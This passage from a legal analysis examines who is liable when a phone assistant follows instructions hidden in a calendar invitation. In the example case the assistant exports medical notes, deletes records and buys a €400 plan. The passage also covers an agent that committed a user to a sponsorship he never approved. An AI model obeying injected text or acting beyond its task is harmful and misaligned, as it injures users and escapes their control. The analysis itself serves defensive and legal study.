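The model supplier in the example case is in a better position than Google was. If it only licensed a general model, it didn't help design the assistant, and the vendor decided when to ask the user for confirmation. A supplier that builds a specialised version for an assistant, as Google reportedly did for Apple, is more exposed. The users would still have to show that the supplier's work caused the defect, and they can't show that by pointing to a confirmation step missing from the vendor's own code.

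### When Section 230 protects a platform

The vendor may argue that federal law blocks these state claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from someone else. Schneier describes in *AI and Liability* how internet companies have used it to avoid responsibility for other people's speech while exercising more and more editorial control.

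Section 230 protects a defendant that provides or uses an interactive computer service if the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A company loses this protection for information that it helped create.

*Diep v. Apple* (2024) shows how well Section 230 protects an app store. Hadona Diep had downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's store and lost her money to the criminals behind it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the statute barred the claims that blamed Apple for allowing the app into the store, because deciding which apps to publish is what a publisher does.

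An app store has less protection for a transaction it carries out itself. In litigation over casino-style apps, players accuse Apple, Google and Meta of profiting from illegal gambling by taking a cut when players buy virtual chips from the apps' developers. In 2022 a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, ruled that Section 230 protected the platforms when they hosted and promoted the apps, but not when they processed the payments. He reached a similar conclusion about payments in September 2025 and allowed an immediate appeal.

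An assistant that exports medical notes looks much more like the payment processor than the app store, because it chooses and calls the function itself. As under the EU's hosting exemption, the vendor may be protected for admitting the fitness app to its store but still be liable for what its assistant did.

The vendor still has a respectable argument for immunity, because a stranger wrote the harmful text. If the users claim that the vendor should have detected and removed it, they are faulting the vendor for not filtering someone else's content, and Section 230 usually bars such claims. The law also covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", as a calendar assistant plainly does.

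The users' claim needn't concern filtering. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit asked whether the duty behind each claim would require a company to monitor third-party content. A duty to ask for confirmation before exporting medical notes would not, because the vendor could meet it without altering any invitation. The users' lawyers should therefore base their case on the missing confirmation. A claim that the model ought to have recognised the hidden text is much closer to a complaint about filtering.

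The model turned the stranger's text into a structured request to the fitness app, so the vendor arguably helped to create that command. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court thought Section 230 probably wouldn't cover generative AI. It adds that the more closely a company shapes a model's output, the weaker its claim to immunity, although the claim is stronger if the system only pieces together other people's words. That analysis assumed that models took no autonomous actions. A vendor whose assistant deletes records has even less reason to expect a publisher's protection.

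### Whether app review or a safety promise creates a duty

Apple and Google tell users that they review apps for safety, so a user might argue that the vendor took on a duty to review them carefully. Section 230 makes this claim difficult because reviewing apps is part of deciding what to publish, but it can still allow a claim that the vendor broke a promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee told her that the company would remove them. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim that Yahoo had handled the removal carelessly, but allowed her to argue that it had broken a promise.

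The court drew the same distinction in *Diep*, holding that Section 230 didn't protect Apple's own statements about the safety of its store. But it found that Diep hadn't described the misleading statements and her reliance on them in enough detail. General advertising about a safe store is a weak basis for a claim if the user can't say which statement they read or what they did because of it.

A precise promise about an assistant would be much more useful to a claimant. A user who turned on Gemini's automation because Google says it is "designed to" require confirmation before purchases could identify exactly what failed. Google could respond that the words "designed to" were true even if the design failed. California's consumer protection law also generally requires the claimant to have lost money or property because of the statement. The user who lost €1,300 might meet that condition,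 but the others, who lost only their privacy, would struggle to meet it unless they had paid for the service.

### Who the assistant acts for

A vendor could also argue that it only supplied software and that the user or the app's developer was responsible for its use. *Mobley v. Workday* weakens that argument. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

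In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant continue his discrimination claims against Workday, whose software employers used to screen applicants. The laws he sued under cover employers and their agents. The judge found that Workday could count as an agent because employers had allegedly let it decide which applicants to reject, a traditional hiring function. She said that a company supplying a simple spreadsheet or email program would not count as one. She has since let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants, but nobody has yet proved that Workday discriminated.

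*Mobley* doesn't directly help the 1,200 users, because negligence law has no equivalent of the discrimination statutes' rule about employers' agents. Still, its reasoning suits an assistant, because the users handed over the job of reading their calendars and choosing which apps to consult. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises advice from the law firm FKKS that courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as a legal actor in its own right and will instead ask which company or person authorised its conduct.

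Schneier would hold whoever deploys the AI responsible. His example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the Canadian tribunal made the airline honour the promise. An assistant on a phone is a harder case, because both the vendor and the user arguably deployed it.

Yao would look at where the AI departed from its task. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship worth about $31,000. Its task covered seeking the meetings but not committing him to that payment. Yao would apply strict product liability, among other rules, to what he calls "autonomous drift," in which an agent makes unapproved calls to other software without checking with the user. His cases don't involve planted text,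 but exporting medical notes when asked for a summary is at least as large a departure.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law leaves other defences intact, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The vendor can therefore still argue that the attacker caused the leak or that the developer wrote a function carelessly.

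### Whose permission counts

When an assistant operates an app through its screen, the app's developer may not have agreed to this and may even object. The main American dispute over this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of covertly entering Amazon's websites (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

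Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without permission, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In March 2026 the trial judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. She held that customers' permission did not override Amazon's refusal.

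The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to address how this law applies to AI agents. The judges examined how the assistant worked. It took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions. Only the user's browser contacted Amazon directly. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person".

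The court decided that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing Amazon, so Perplexity didn't need Amazon's permission under this law. It therefore didn't quite decide whether a user's consent overrides a service's objection. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an AI assistant. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling as a correction of a bad precedent.

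The ruling assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success at an early stage. Cooley notes that the outcome could change if an AI company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute in which LinkedIn lost a major appeal under the hacking law but later relied on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction against a company that had copied its data.

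The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then shifted its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that accusation concerns whether those servers contacted Amazon directly, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

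Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's shopping assistant. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon argues that agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision not to take part. This is reasonable, since Amazon has to deal with mistaken orders, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on pages it designs. Its contract argument is awkward for its customers, because they are the ones who agreed to the conditions.

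Gemini's screen automation on Android resembles Perplexity's design, because the app runs on the user's phone and the assistant works from screenshots. A developer who objects to it would probably lose a claim under the hacking law in the western states, as long as the phone itself connects to the developer's servers. A vendor whose assistant runs on the vendor's own servers and contacts the app's servers directly would be more exposed to such a claim. The developer's better options are technical barriers and terms that forbid automated use.

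The ruling helps a vendor much less when an injured user sues it. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for its assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims". A user who lets an assistant open a fitness app hasn't agreed to let it send medical notes to whoever planted an instruction in the calendar. If the developer had told the vendor to keep out and the vendor ignored the objection, a court could also treat that as evidence of carelessness. And if an assistant is legally a tool, it is easier to argue that it is a product and that its maker is liable for its design.

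### How the claims compare

The table applies California law to the example case. For the developer's hacking claim, it assumes instead that the assistant operated the app's screen without an invitation.

| Claim | Against | Strongest obstacle | How the example case fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Platform vendor | Many of the losses may not count as damage | Strong on fault; arguable for Harm B, weak for Harms A and C |
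| Negligence | App developer | The same limits on damage | Arguable for Harm B because there was no undo; weak for Harms A and C |
| Negligence | Model supplier | The vendor decided when to ask the user | Weak for all three harms |
| Design defect | Platform vendor | Courts may not treat software as a product or deleted records as property | Arguable for Harm B only |
| Design defect | App developer | The same doubts, and the records may count as part of the app | Weaker than the claim against the vendor |
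| Defective component | Model supplier | The missing confirmation was in the vendor's code | Weak unless the supplier helped to design the assistant |
| Medical privacy statute | App developer | Proof that the stranger viewed the notes | The best claim for Harm A, worth up to $1.2 million |
| Privacy statute's fixed damages | Platform vendor or app developer | The vendor may not have held the notes; the developer may be too small | Uncertain for Harm A |
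| Broken safety promise | Platform vendor | The user needs a specific promise, reliance and a financial loss | Possible for Harms B and C if the vendor made such a promise |
| Careless app review | Platform vendor, as the app store | Section 230 | Probably fails |
| Hacking law, claimed by the developer | Platform vendor | The user, not the vendor, "accessed" the service | Probably fails if the assistant works through the user's phone |
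| Hacking law | Attacker | Finding the attacker | Strong on paper but probably worth nothing |

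## What the user answers for, including unauthorised payments

Every company in the example case can blame the user, who installed the fitness app, left the assistant's access on and, in Harm C, tapped "confirm". Only the tap is likely to cost the user much, and whether it does depends on what the screen showed.

A user is at fault if they took less care of their own interests than a reasonable person would. In California a court then reduces the damages by the user's share of the blame, and EU product liability law has a similar rule. Installing an app from the platform's own store isn't careless. Leaving access on is hardly more careless, since it can be the default on Android. To avoid the harm, a user who knew about the setting would still have had to foresee an attack that the vendor had not stopped despite five months' notice. The 1,200 people in Harm A only asked for a summary, so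 their damages should not be reduced.

The user's responsibility changes if they knowingly took a specific risk, for example by switching off confirmations after a clear warning or by continuing to use the assistant after it placed a strange order.

### Agreeing to a goal and agreeing to the means

Yao's *Acting with AI* separates the goal a user sets from the means the agent chooses. In the Davos case, Yao treats the sponsorship as a means that served the man's goal of getting meetings but that he never approved.

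Yao then borrows from the law on independent contractors. Someone who hires a contractor for a result and lets the contractor choose the method generally doesn't answer for harm the method causes. By analogy, a user who asks an agent to arrange meetings isn't responsible if it makes a five-figure commitment. Responsibility could fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The user would share it if they had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts or make payments.

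In reality, the man eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend, after he said he couldn't pay and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. The analogy is also imperfect because the contractor rule decides who compensates an injured outsider, whereas the organisers wanted to enforce a deal. In contract law, it matters whether the agent had authority or the other side could reasonably believe it did.

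Yao would have a court check the agent's log for each harmful step. The court would ask whether the user set a goal and a chain of steps connects it to the harm, whether the step stayed within the permissions the user had granted, and whether it was a high-risk action, such as spending money, taken without confirmation. In Harm C, the log would show a request for a summary followed by a purchase, connected only by the attacker's text. Yao would call that autonomous drift, for which the user bears no responsibility.

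Yao's drift category may not fit here, because it assumes that the agent never checked with the user, and this user tapped a prompt. If the prompt described the purchase, the user arguably adopted the purchase by tapping.

Payment lawyers face a similar problem with budgets. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a UK user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The user has approved a limit but no particular purchase. The firm suggests regulators may split authorisation into stages, starting with whether the user authorised the agent to act within set limits.

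### What a confirmation has to show

Under Yao's proposed standard, an agent must describe a high-risk act and get the user's approval before doing it. For a purchase, the description should include the item, the seller, the total price and whether the charge repeats. For an export, it should include the records and the destination address. A deletion prompt should also show whether the app can restore the data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts in general should make clear whether an action can be undone.

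Ordinary code should fill in these details from the function call, because if the model writes the approval prompt, injected text can make it describe a €400 purchase as "finish your summary". The details must also stay fixed after the user approves them. EU payment rules already require something close to this for most online payments. The bank has to show the payer the amount and the payee, and the approval code works only for that amount and payee, so it fails if injected text later changes €40 to €400.

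The safeguard is much weaker if the change comes before the prompt. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber €80, and hidden text in the emailed invoice replaces the account number. The bank accurately displays the attacker's account number, but the user doesn't know the plumber's, so they approve the payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also compared the payee's name with the account number, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). That check should catch the switch unless the attacker also changed the name, in which case the user's only clue is an unfamiliar name.

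Blaming a user for missing a changed account number would be harsh, but approving ten times the expected price when it is shown in large type is harder to excuse. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects disputes to focus on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

The best measurements of how users respond to permission prompts come from coding agents, which ask developers before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve every kind of prompt as readily.

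The same article describes a controlled experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

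Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own files or money, and a computer command is much harder to judge than "coaching plan, €400". Someone using a phone probably sees few purchase prompts in a day, so the early-session figure is the closer comparison. I expect more than 17% of people would stop at an unexpected price.

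The user's review was part of the problem in 105 of the 290 incident reports covered by *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Users had let actions run without prompts in 80 of the 105, and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups. One typical prompt asked for permission to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained. The reports show that many prompts give users little to judge, but they can't be used to calculate how often users approve prompts because they cover only failures.

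If six in seven professionals approve a dangerous command, a user who approves one is behaving like most people. That isn't a complete defence, since a court can decide that a common habit is careless. But when most people approve such commands, a tap on "approve" is poor evidence that the user understood the risk, and a vendor that relies on these taps as its main safeguard should expect most of them to be automatic. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference.

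### Unauthorised transfers in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. Under the act, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The bank has to prove that the consumer authorised a disputed transfer. If it can't, the consumer's loss depends on how quickly they reported the problem:

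- They lose at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that someone has lost or stolen their card or code.
- They lose at most $500 if they take longer.
- They can lose any amount taken more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer, if they still haven't reported it.

The first two limits concern a lost or stolen card or code. If the attacker never had the card or code, a user who reports the charge within the 60 days should owe nothing. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a bank can't impose any of the loss unless it has first given the consumer certain information, such as whom to notify. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise the limits.

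The difficulty is that the act doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion makes sense when someone lends a card to a cousin who then overspends. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies it to AI as well, so a consumer who gives an agent their credentials is presumed to have authorised its payments, even those outside the task. Goodwin considers this largely settled between users and banks, and sees the real risk in disputes between users and platforms.

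The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents banks, is less sure, finding that the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by AI agents. That caution seems right for injected instructions. A user who saves a debit card with an assistant gives access to the vendor, not to the attacker. If the assistant is only a tool, the attacker arguably initiated the purchase, so the exclusion would not apply. If the vendor initiated it, the exclusion applies and the user pays. No US court appears to have decided which view is correct.

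The bank might also argue that the user in Harm C received a benefit, the coaching plan, but that argument is weak if the user never opened the plan. The platform's terms can't waive the user's rights against the bank, because the act makes such waivers void.

The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may have to cover losses from agents' mistakes, since they can also be liable for "incorrect" transfers. Credit cards fall under a different federal law, which caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. That law also lets cardholders dispute a charge for services they didn't accept, which would fit the case of an unwanted coaching plan well.

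### Authorisation and gross negligence in the European Union

The current EU rules are in a 2015 directive known as PSD2. The law firm Ashurst explains that a payment is authorised under the directive only if the payer consented to its execution. The bank has the burden of proof, and a record that the payer passed its security check isn't necessarily enough.

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the payer of fraud. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used their card or security details, but not if they couldn't have detected the theft beforehand. They bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they intentionally or through gross negligence failed to protect the card and its security details. Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN next to the card, and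 leaving a mainstream assistant switched on is far less careless than that.

All of this applies only to unauthorised payments. Once the payer has consented, however carelessly, the bank usually owes nothing. An exception that could matter in Harm C covers payments made through the seller, such as card payments. The payer can reclaim such a payment within eight weeks if they never approved an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected.

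A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules, but it isn't law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The Portugal Brief reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December and the final vote is listed for 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 at the earliest.

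The agreed text, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), could help victims of injected instructions. Under it, a payment is not authorised if it was "initiated or modified by a third party" acting without the user's consent. An attacker who plants a purchase order in an invitation fits that description fairly well. The bank would reply that the user consented by tapping, and the text doesn't settle which argument is correct.

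Another change will let banks withhold the next-day refund while they investigate suspected gross negligence as well as fraud. They will then have 15 business days to pay or explain their refusal. But they must first ask the user what happened, and they can't treat the user's silence as proof.

The best-known part of the reform, refunds for people tricked into approving a payment, won't help in Harm C. It covers only consumers manipulated by a fraudster posing as their bank, and here the attacker manipulated the model. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, argues that regulation hasn't caught up with this shift from deceiving people to manipulating models.

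The new rules should at least produce better prompts. A seller can sometimes skip the bank's security check by classifying a payment as seller-initiated, for example under a subscription. Berryman (2026) explains in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request won't qualify as seller-initiated. Banks will also have to let customers set spending limits, and a limit of €100 per payment would have stopped the coaching plan purchase.

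### Contracts made by electronic agents

Whether the bank must refund a payment is separate from whether the user owes the seller anything. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. It allows two such programs to make a binding contract even if nobody knew about it. A federal law from 2000 also recognises these contracts, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind.

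The drafters' comments on the 1999 act describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. That doesn't settle whether a purchase chosen by an attacker is attributable to the user.

The act also lets a person cancel the result of an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The rule covers a person's own error, so it fits a mistaken tap better than a purchase that the user's assistant made alone. Other mistakes fall under ordinary contract law.

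EU consumer law is stricter with sellers. Before an online order, the seller must clearly display the main features and total price, and the button must make plain that pressing it creates a duty to pay. Otherwise the consumer isn't bound. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count. Consumers can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, and they have up to 12 more months if the seller never told them about that right.

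Rules written for AI agents may follow. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that the proposed Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026 would cover consumer contracts made by AI agents and require control settings for users.

### Who bears the €400

Suppose the user in Harm C had saved a debit card and the bank showed no screen of its own. The user reported the charge within a few days and never opened the coaching plan.

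If the prompt truthfully showed "coaching plan, €400", the bank probably owes nothing in California or the EU, because the user approved a specific purchase at a stated price, even though they had asked for a summary. In California, the user would bear the €400 unless the developer or the app store chose to refund it. The mistake rule wouldn't help because the prompt gave the user a chance to stop, and California has no general right to cancel an online purchase.

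In the EU, the same user could withdraw from the purchase and recover the €400 from the developer. They might not need to withdraw, because a button labelled "confirm" doesn't mention payment. The rule on button labels protects the consumer whoever designed the button, even if the developer objects that the platform did. The user would bear the €400 only if they missed the withdrawal period and a court accepted the label.

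If the prompt showed only "continue?", the user agreed to continue with a summary but did not agree to pay anyone. An EU bank should refund the €400 by the end of the next business day. The €50 deduction shouldn't apply, because the user couldn't have noticed the problem. If the bank insisted that the tap was consent, the user could rely on the exception for payments without an agreed amount. The bank would normally try to recover the money from the developer through the card network.

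In California, the user with the "continue?" prompt has a strong claim against the developer. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold website visitors to terms in small grey type merely because they had pressed a "continue" button. A user who saw no price has a better case than those visitors, so the developer should return the €400. Whether the bank must refund the money is less certain, because the user had saved a card with the assistant. If the bank refused and the developer had gone out of business, the user could bear the loss.

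The user also needs evidence of which prompt appeared. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The platform vendor probably has the prompt's wording, and the user should ask for it immediately. If nobody kept it, the missing record should help the user in a dispute with the bank, because the bank has to prove authorisation under both systems.

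## Dividing the loss between the companies

The attacker in the example case will probably never pay anything, and the users should bear little or none of the loss. That leaves the platform vendor, the app developer and the model supplier to divide it. For simplicity, we assume that every part of the loss is recoverable from all three companies. Paying 1,200 users €100 each costs €120,000, restoring the deleted records costs €900, refunding the coaching plan costs €400 and notifying people about the leak costs €30,000. The total is €151,300. The leak and its notices account for €150,000 of this, so the companies will mostly argue about Harm A.

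### Who pays first and who can claim it back

Since joint and several liability lets the users collect the full amount from one company, they will usually choose the vendor, which is rich and easy to find. The vendor can then seek *recourse*, which means recovering the other companies' shares from them. The users don't have to wait while the companies argue, and if one company can't pay, the others make up the difference.

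The GDPR's chapter on *Remedies, liability and penalties* gives this right to a controller that has "paid full compensation". A developer that settled with users for €60 each might therefore need another legal basis for its claim. The EU's product liability directive leaves recourse to national law, so the result could vary by country. French courts, for example, have traditionally not let a party at fault recover from one liable only as the keeper of a dangerous thing. If they treated defective software the same way, a careless vendor might recover nothing from a developer whose liability didn't depend on fault.

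In *American Motorcycle v. Superior Court* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed wrongdoers to recover from one another in proportion to their negligence. But joint liability in California no longer covers non-economic damages, such as compensation for distress. Each wrongdoer owes only its own share of those, according to a 1996 decision quoted by Alexi, a legal research service. Some states have gone further. Arizona abolished joint and several liability for most cases in 1987, according to Mendelson's *Tort Reform*.

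A judge or jury sets each party's share of the loss. In a road accident, according to *Dividing Responsibility* (2020), they may weigh the conduct of the driver, the victim and the manufacturer that fitted a truck with faulty brakes. American courts generally consider how careless each party was, whether it knew of the danger and how directly its conduct led to the harm. Control matters because a company that couldn't change something is hardly careless for leaving it alone. There is no formula, so two juries could hear the same evidence and choose different percentages.

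### The records each company holds

To prove another company's share, a company usually needs records that the other company holds.

| Who holds them | Records | What they could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Platform vendor | The text the model had read, the function calls it requested, the wording of each prompt and the user's answer | Whether the invitation triggered the export and whether anyone approved it |
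| Platform vendor | The export function's risk rating, the date of the earlier report and the date of every fix | Whether the vendor could have acted sooner |
| App developer | Logs of each call and its inputs, the function's code and its revision history | Which address received the notes and whether the developer had considered restricting it |
| Model supplier | Results of attack tests, documentation of known weaknesses and the release date of each version | Whether the model resisted injections worse than comparable models, and whether the vendor knew |
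| Users | The invitation, the assistant's activity history and any screenshots | What they asked for and what they saw |

Several proposals from 2026 would make companies keep such records. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition that Google and Microsoft helped found, calls for more evidence as an agent becomes more independent. If people approve or supervise the agent's actions, the records should show that the approvals or limits work and when the agent tried to exceed its limits. An agent that acts with less supervision also needs comprehensive logs of its actions.

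*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic study of agents that act inside users' accounts, proposes that the agent's provider log every authorisation, confirmation and unusual outcome. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes also examining design documents, code histories and the company's own attack tests. In its main hypothetical case, an AI logs a "high probability of copyright infringement" and goes ahead anyway. The developer would find it hard to call the infringement unforeseeable after its own system had flagged it. In the example case, the most damaging record might be the low risk rating, read alongside the report the vendor had received five months earlier.

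The dates of fixes matter too. If the vendor raised the rating two days after the attack, it will struggle to argue that five months was too short to do so. California courts may accept a later repair as evidence that the repair was possible, though not as evidence of negligence.

### When nobody kept the records

The EU directive's presumption against a manufacturer that fails to disclose evidence helps the injured person, but may not help a company seeking recourse. The directive lets someone who has taken over the injured person's rights, such as an insurer that has paid the €900, bring the claim. Whether a vendor that has paid could do the same depends on national law. A vendor that deleted its own logs could therefore lose to the users and then fail to prove that the developer owes a share.

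Zhang and Xu would hold the agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs. That would give providers a strong reason to keep them, but it conflicts with privacy designs like Apple's, in which the servers retain nothing. A provider could keep logs and still protect privacy by storing a short record on the user's phone. The record would include the function's name, its inputs, the prompt and the user's answer, but not the rest of the conversation. It would have to last longer than the seven days that Android keeps its own records.

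Sometimes the missing record is the one that identifies the culprit. Suppose a user had given two companies' assistants access to the fitness app. Since Android hides the caller's identity from the app, the developer would know that an export ran but not which assistant requested it. Krupa-Lipińska, in *The Problem Of The Indeterminate Defendant In Tort Law In Europe*, describes three ways in which the law can respond:

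- Under an all-or-nothing rule, the user recovers nothing from either vendor without proof of which one was responsible.
- Under joint and several liability, each vendor owes the full €100, and the one that pays can seek recourse from the other.
- Under proportional liability, each vendor pays according to the probability that it caused the leak, so €50 each if the evidence points equally to both.

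### Making the cheapest preventer pay

Economists who study accident law want to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the loss should therefore generally fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because this gives that party a reason to avoid it. Compensation law already has this aim in part. Van den Bergh and Visscher's *The Principles of European Tort Law*, an economic review of a proposed set of common European rules, points out that damages under those rules also serve to prevent harm.

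The American judge Learned Hand had expressed a similar idea as a formula in 1947. A party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the fitness app's developer could have spent €2,000 to limit exports to the user's own email address. That would have prevented a €150,000 loss, so it was worth doing if the chance of such an attack was above about 1.3%.

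Suppose the vendor would have had to spend €100,000 to make its assistant ask before every export of health data, while each developer could have fixed its own app for €2,000. For this app alone, the developer's fix is far cheaper. But if 1,000 apps on the platform have similar functions, the vendor's fix costs only €100 per app. Considering only the app that the attacker happened to choose therefore makes the developer seem a better candidate to bear the loss than it is.

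Zhang and Xu reach a similar principle, that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Their allocation table covers four parties:

- The agent's provider is responsible for actions outside the task, privacy breaches the agent causes and missing logs.
- The host platform, meaning the service on which the user has an account, is responsible for blocking certified agents without good reason and for careless security in its own interface.
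- The account holder is responsible for malicious instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings.
- The certifier, an independent body that would check agents, is responsible for corrupt or grossly negligent reviews and for failing to update its standards after known risks.

In the example case, the platform vendor is the agent's provider and the fitness app is the host. The vendor would pay for most of Harm A, because exporting medical notes was outside the task. The developer would pay some of it if accepting any address counts as careless interface security. The table has no row for a separate model supplier. Zhang and Xu also acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule.

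A court rarely knows what each precaution would have cost, and each company has a reason to exaggerate its own figure. Putting the whole loss on one company would also leave the other with no financial reason to take cheap precautions. Defenders of the economic approach can answer this second objection by proposing that each company be held to its own standard of care. A company that took every worthwhile precaution would then pay nothing, so both would have a reason to act. The court would still have to estimate the costs, but in the example case a rough estimate is enough, because both missing precautions were cheap compared with €150,000.

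### Making whoever controlled the failed check pay

Cloud companies faced a similar dispute when businesses moved their data onto cloud servers. They settled on a shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures its infrastructure and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) argues for the same approach to AI. Its author works for a security company whose researchers reported flaws in several AI tools, and the vendors almost always replied that prompt injection was outside the scope of their security programmes. Under the proposal, a vendor whose AI connects to other companies' tools would be responsible for permissions, safe interfaces and keeping the tools apart. The customer would vet the tools and manage the connections.

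CoSAI's more detailed version assigns each component or activity to exactly one accountable party, so that companies can't blame one another. In its example, a prompt injection attack makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform answers for isolating its customers from one another. The application's developer answers for guardrails and for limits on the data the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data and responding to the incident.

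CoSAI gives the agent's platform provider the main responsibility for safety controls on tools and the application's developer a supporting role. This fits the export in Harm A well, because the vendor decided when the assistant had to ask and the developer could have added a second check.

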